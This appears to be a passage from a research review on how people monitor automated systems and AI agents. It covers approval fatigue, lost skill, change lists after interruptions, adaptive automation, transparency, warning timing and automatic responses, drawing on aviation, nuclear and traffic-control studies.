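Trusting the tests is often reasonable, but the fruit fly task shows how it can fail. A test that checks only the final number can't detect a wrong method that happens to produce the right number. Expertise may also help less when the task changes slightly. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers can rely too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

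Someone else's code is hard to review even when a human wrote it. To measure an out-of-the-loop effect, researchers would have to give the same faulty code to developers who wrote it with an agent and to developers who wrote it themselves, and compare how quickly each group found the fault.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. To judge each request properly, they would have to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done and what it is doing, and current interfaces give them little help. They also get less practice at the work itself. This is largely Bainbridge's 1983 argument, which the paper cites, applied to agents.

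This is a position paper from August 2026, not an experiment. Its claim about approvals is plausible given what happens on long watches with few signals. The evidence for lost skill is less direct. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people's brain activity was less connected when they wrote essays with a language model, but they were getting help, not supervising an agent. Passi is also an author of the laboratory fieldwork, so the two works are not fully independent.

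A direct test would take months. Before anyone started using agents, researchers would have to measure how well each person finds errors. Some people would then supervise agents while others kept doing the work themselves, and researchers would test both groups again.

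## What helps a monitor keep up or recover?

After an interruption, people catch up fastest with a list of what has changed. In one experiment, ten minutes of manual work made people better at catching automation failures afterward. Displays that explain what the automation is doing have had mixed results. No single remedy addresses every cause, since a list of changes can't restore a lost skill, and practice won't help someone who is looking at a phone. Some failures happen too fast for any monitor to handle, so they require an automatic response.

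### Less to remember

Most displays show only current values, so a person who comes back from a phone call has to remember the earlier ones to see what has changed. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) tested several ways of helping people spot the changes. Thirty-five people watched about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft speeding up, suddenly losing height or coming within a certain range of their ship. Each 15-minute scenario had about 36 of these changes. The screen went blank five times, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

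One group had only the current display. Each of the others had one of these aids:

- a replay button, which showed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed
- the same replay, with red triangles marking the aircraft that had changed
- red triangles on the live display, with no replay
- a table that listed each change with its time, the aircraft and a short description

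| Aid | Time to report a change that happened on screen | Time to report a change that happened during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 s | 23 s |
| Plain replay | 22 s | 32 s |
| Table of changes | 1 s | 10 s |

These times leave out the interruption itself. People with the table missed nothing, and after an interruption they were 57% faster than people with no aid. The plain replay was worse than no aid.

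A replay shows people what they missed, but they still have to spot the changes themselves. Replaying a two-minute interruption takes six seconds, during which five or six changes go by among 50 moving aircraft and the person can't watch the live display. People still kept using the plain replay, about 32 times per scenario. St. John and colleagues think these people overestimated their own powers of observation.

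The red triangles on the live display helped people find the right aircraft, so they missed few changes. But these people also made the most errors, because they often had to guess what had changed. Drawing someone's attention to an aircraft isn't enough if they have forgotten or never taken in its earlier speed or height.

The conditions of this experiment favored the table. The computer detected every significant change correctly, and the table listed exactly what people had to report, so they could almost copy from it. The researchers were also testing a table they had developed themselves, with only about seven people in each group. The experiment shows how much a perfect list can help, but a list used in practice would miss some changes and include others that don't matter.

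St. John and Smallman (2006) reported in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that people without an aid missed as many as 48% of the changes that happened during interruptions and 30% of those that happened while they were watching. A list of changes is therefore useful even to someone who is never interrupted.

Adding information to a display can hide what was already there. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people took 29% longer to find critical changes when circles marked them on the map than when a table beside the map listed them. In a different task, people supervising a team on a mission did better when new messages appeared directly on the map. St. John and Smallman suggest that the clutter may be worth it just after an interruption, when catching up is the person's main job, but not during ordinary monitoring.

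Bainbridge recommended showing target values beside the actual ones so that the monitor doesn't have to remember what is normal. This is simple if the target never changes. In a batch process, where a temperature may have to rise and fall on a schedule, the computer has to work out the right value for each moment. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer able to do that could also compare the values and sound an alarm.

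She also worried about operators who get used to computer-generated displays and then lose them in an emergency. One proposal she thought sensible was to wire the most important instruments directly to the plant and use computer screens for the details. She also thought operators should never have to switch between screens to make a single decision, since they would have to remember one screen while reading the other. Yntema's rules for presenting variables also reduce the load on memory, by making the values harder to confuse.

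### More involvement

A list of changes doesn't help someone who has stopped checking, or who reads it without working out what it means. Letting people make part of the decision might help with both problems, as Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment suggested.

*Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins's (2020) review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. Students ran a simulated environmental control system with a program that helped them deal with faults. At the lowest level of automation, the program guided them in finding the fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. At the highest, it also carried out the repair unless the student objected within 45 seconds. The program failed on 10% of trials. When it did, students coped more consistently at the lowest level than at the other two, partly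 because the level of automation changed how they looked for information.

Keeping the final step for a person may not be enough, though, because they can approve it without checking the automation's work. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students used a program that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft. When the program was wrong, they followed it about half the time. The rate was about the same whether the program only made the diagnosis, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair once they approved.

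Another approach is to give people the whole task back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while watching for failures in an automated routine that checked the engines. Halfway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, everyone in one group took over the engine checks for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. For the comparison groups, the checks stayed automated throughout.

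All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that had been given the task back caught significantly more. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. With that improvement, a hypothetical monitor who had been catching 30% of failures would catch about 50% and still miss the other half.

Why this worked is less clear. Doing the checks by hand may have taught people how the engines behaved, as controlling the cursor did for Kessel and Wickens's students. Or it may just have reminded them that the engines needed watching. In Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, people monitored better when the automation's reliability kept changing, even though they never did its job by hand. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by interrupting the routine for ten minutes without having people check the engines by hand.

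The experiment is an early example of adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes during the task. The change can depend on the person's performance, workload or body signals. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance while everything was working. But the 1996 experiment was the only direct test they found of whether it helps people deal with automation failures, and its participants were not professionals.

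Switching tasks between a person and an automated system can also disrupt the work. Di Nocera and colleagues had students play Tetris, sometimes with a display that showed where the falling block would land. Turning the display on or off disrupted their play. In another study, switching hurt performance when people were very busy. A system that reacts to every small change in workload could keep handing a task back and forth. Taylor and colleagues suggest a short delay before each switch, so that the system responds only to changes that last.

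People usually prefer to decide for themselves when to hand over a task. This avoids surprises, but it adds a decision when they are busiest. It also does little to help someone who doesn't realize their attention has drifted.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies and found that adaptive automation had a modest benefit for safety, with an effect size of about 0.30. At that size, the average person using adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of people without it. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.55. It also mixes tests of awareness with tests of how people handled failures, and some studies compared adaptive automation with manual work instead of fixed automation. Only two studies tested how well people could do the task by hand afterward, and their results were mixed.

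Keeping up a skill takes practice over months or years. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using simulators where manual control would be absurd. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. They should also practice the thinking that manual control requires, since the airline pilots in Casner's study had more trouble with that than with hand-flying.

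Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Good automation can also make training more expensive. Operators of a very reliable plant may need the most training because they get less practice at work than operators of a plant that often goes wrong.

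### More understanding

Designers can also make automation show what it is doing and why, which human factors researchers call transparency. Engineers in some other fields use the word for the opposite, a system that works so smoothly that the user never notices it.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly the second kind can go wrong. Its larger engines made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down without alerting them. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes how faulty sensors set off MCAS on two flights, both of which crashed as the pilots fought against it. Boeing had considered a warning light for MCAS failures but did not install a separate one, and the flight manual didn't mention the system.

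Transparency might have helped these pilots a great deal, but we can't tell how much from two accidents, because the pilots also had no training on MCAS. Hidden automation can also work well. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without giving the driver an explanation, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to add one.

In nuclear plants, the evidence for transparency is best for simple automation. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) drew on three studies of licensed crews in full-scope simulators and concluded that transparency may be a powerful way to make up for the hidden effects of automation on individual components. They were more cautious about automation that behaves like an independent agent. Showing everything can also overload operators and distract them from their main tasks, as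 transparency did in a 2009 experiment at Halden.

Tests of a US military framework for making computer agents transparent have been disappointing. Skraaning and colleagues report that more transparency improved performance in some experiments but not in others. Situation awareness improved slightly in one experiment and did not improve in another, and no measurements of it were reported for three others. Researchers had applied the framework in different ways, even within the same laboratory, so a null result could mean that a particular display was poor.

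The most encouraging results come from air traffic control. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes how Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues tested 48 people with air traffic control experience. A computer advised them how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a maneuver that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes.

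People did much worse when the advice first failed, but the drop was far smaller when they had the side view. With it, they also did slightly better when the advice was correct, and they knew more about the traffic. Leaving more of the work to people would also soften a failure, but it would give up some of the benefit of automation, so Wickens calls the side view a possible "free lunch".

The side view showed altitudes in a way that made conflicts easy to see, unlike an ordinary radar screen, but it did not explain how the computer had reached its advice. Wickens counts the side view as transparency because it reveals the data the automation is using. A designer could still draw the narrower lesson that people catch bad advice more easily when they can check it at a glance.

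Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that more transparency also made people more accurate in deciding when to rely on automation. Letting people choose how much information to see did not help more than a fixed setting.

Operators might learn less about how a plant works from a very clear display because, as Bainbridge noted, people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. An operator who can read the plant's state without effort should react quickly, but may be less prepared when the display fails or an unfamiliar fault occurs.

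### Better timing

An earlier warning gives people more time to look around before they act. Drivers in Samuel and colleagues' simulator needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards properly, so a warning three seconds ahead could give a driver time to start braking but to do little else.

The further ahead a system has to predict, the more often it will probably be wrong. Suppose that 1 in 100 situations really needs a takeover, and a system warns of 95% of those. If it also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other situations, about half of its warnings are real. If warning earlier raises the false alarm rate to 5%, only about one warning in six is real, and people may start to ignore the warnings.

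A warning also helps little if people can't use the time it gives them. In the experiment with the replay and the table, everyone heard a signal ten seconds before the screen came back. People with no aid still took 23 seconds to report each change they had missed, probably because they had nothing to look at while they waited.

St. John and Smallman divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, finding one's place again, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean and what to do. A good handover routine could support each stage. The person could finish the current step and leave a note before turning away, then use the note and a list of changes on returning. Interruptions that can wait should come at a natural break. In one observational study, members of a team listened to each other over open radio channels and waited for a lull before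 speaking.

Process operators who came in early for their shift could catch up by watching the plant while someone else was still running it. Automation could give people the same opportunity by staying in control while they catch up. To do this, it must still work safely after it signals that a person is needed, which a broken system may not be able to do.

Ideally, a system would detect that a person had lost track before anything went wrong. In 1981, Rouse suggested that a computer could follow operators' eye movements to check that they were looking at the right instruments. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to go further and estimate what people knew.

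Thirty-one people did four simulated flying tasks at once for 24 minutes while sensors recorded their brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The simulation stopped 12 times. At each stop, people answered 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. The researchers then built models to predict the scores from the sensor data. They measured accuracy by

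Q² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0.

| What the model predicted | One model using all the sensors | Separate models for each sensor, combined | Only brain waves (EEG) and eye tracking, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the facts | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
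| Understanding them | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total awareness | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Even at the best figure, 0.48, the typical error was only about 28% smaller than if the model had always predicted the average. Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for real operations.

The accuracy could be lower still for a new operator, because the models were trained on other parts of the same people's sessions. Smith and colleagues also averaged each score with those before and after it, so the test scores overlapped with the training scores. The averaging covered about six minutes, which makes the method much too slow to catch a driver who has looked away for five seconds. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should be enough for that, though it can't show whether someone who is looking at the road understands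 what is happening there.

Measuring workload may be more practical. O'Hara and Higgins describe a study by Sebok and colleagues in which students tracked a target and received help when their brain waves suggested overload. They did better than students who received help on the same schedule regardless of their own workload. This is good evidence that the timing of help matters, but the students were tracking by hand, not watching for automation failures.

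### Less reliance on the monitor

Some remedies try to force people to pay attention. Bainbridge dismissed one of these, having operators keep logs, because people can fill in a log without thinking. She also rejected making the computer fail on purpose to give operators more failures to find, because operators would stop trusting it. Distrust can hurt performance. In a study by Ephrath, people performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

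Bainbridge concluded that if an operator has to notice a rare event quickly, a machine should detect it and sound an alarm. A second alarm may be necessary to show that the first has failed. Too many alarms confuse people, though, so a large plant also needs a way to sort them.

She also argued that automation should fail obviously. A gradual decline is hard for a monitor to see, though engineers often admire systems that get worse gradually instead of stopping. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot on Flight 006 did. She proposed that automation detect and report unusual movements in what it controls. On that flight, an alarm could have sounded when the autopilot was holding the wheel far to the left, well before it reached its limit.

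How much to leave to the operator depends mainly on how much time there is:

| Situation | Bainbridge's remedy |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and act |
| There is less time, but the failure is not immediate | Drill operators in a fixed response, and automate any steps they would not have time for |
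| The process fails within seconds and without warning | Provide a reliable automatic response, or don't build the process if a failure would be unacceptable |

Drilled responses gain time because people can carry them out without first understanding the whole situation. They require frequent practice in a realistic simulator, and they work only if the designers have thought of every type of failure.

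Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that an automatic response can be the best protection. But MCAS also responded automatically, and faulty sensor readings made it push two planes toward the ground. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that MCAS might have been safe without being visible to pilots if it had required several sensors to agree.
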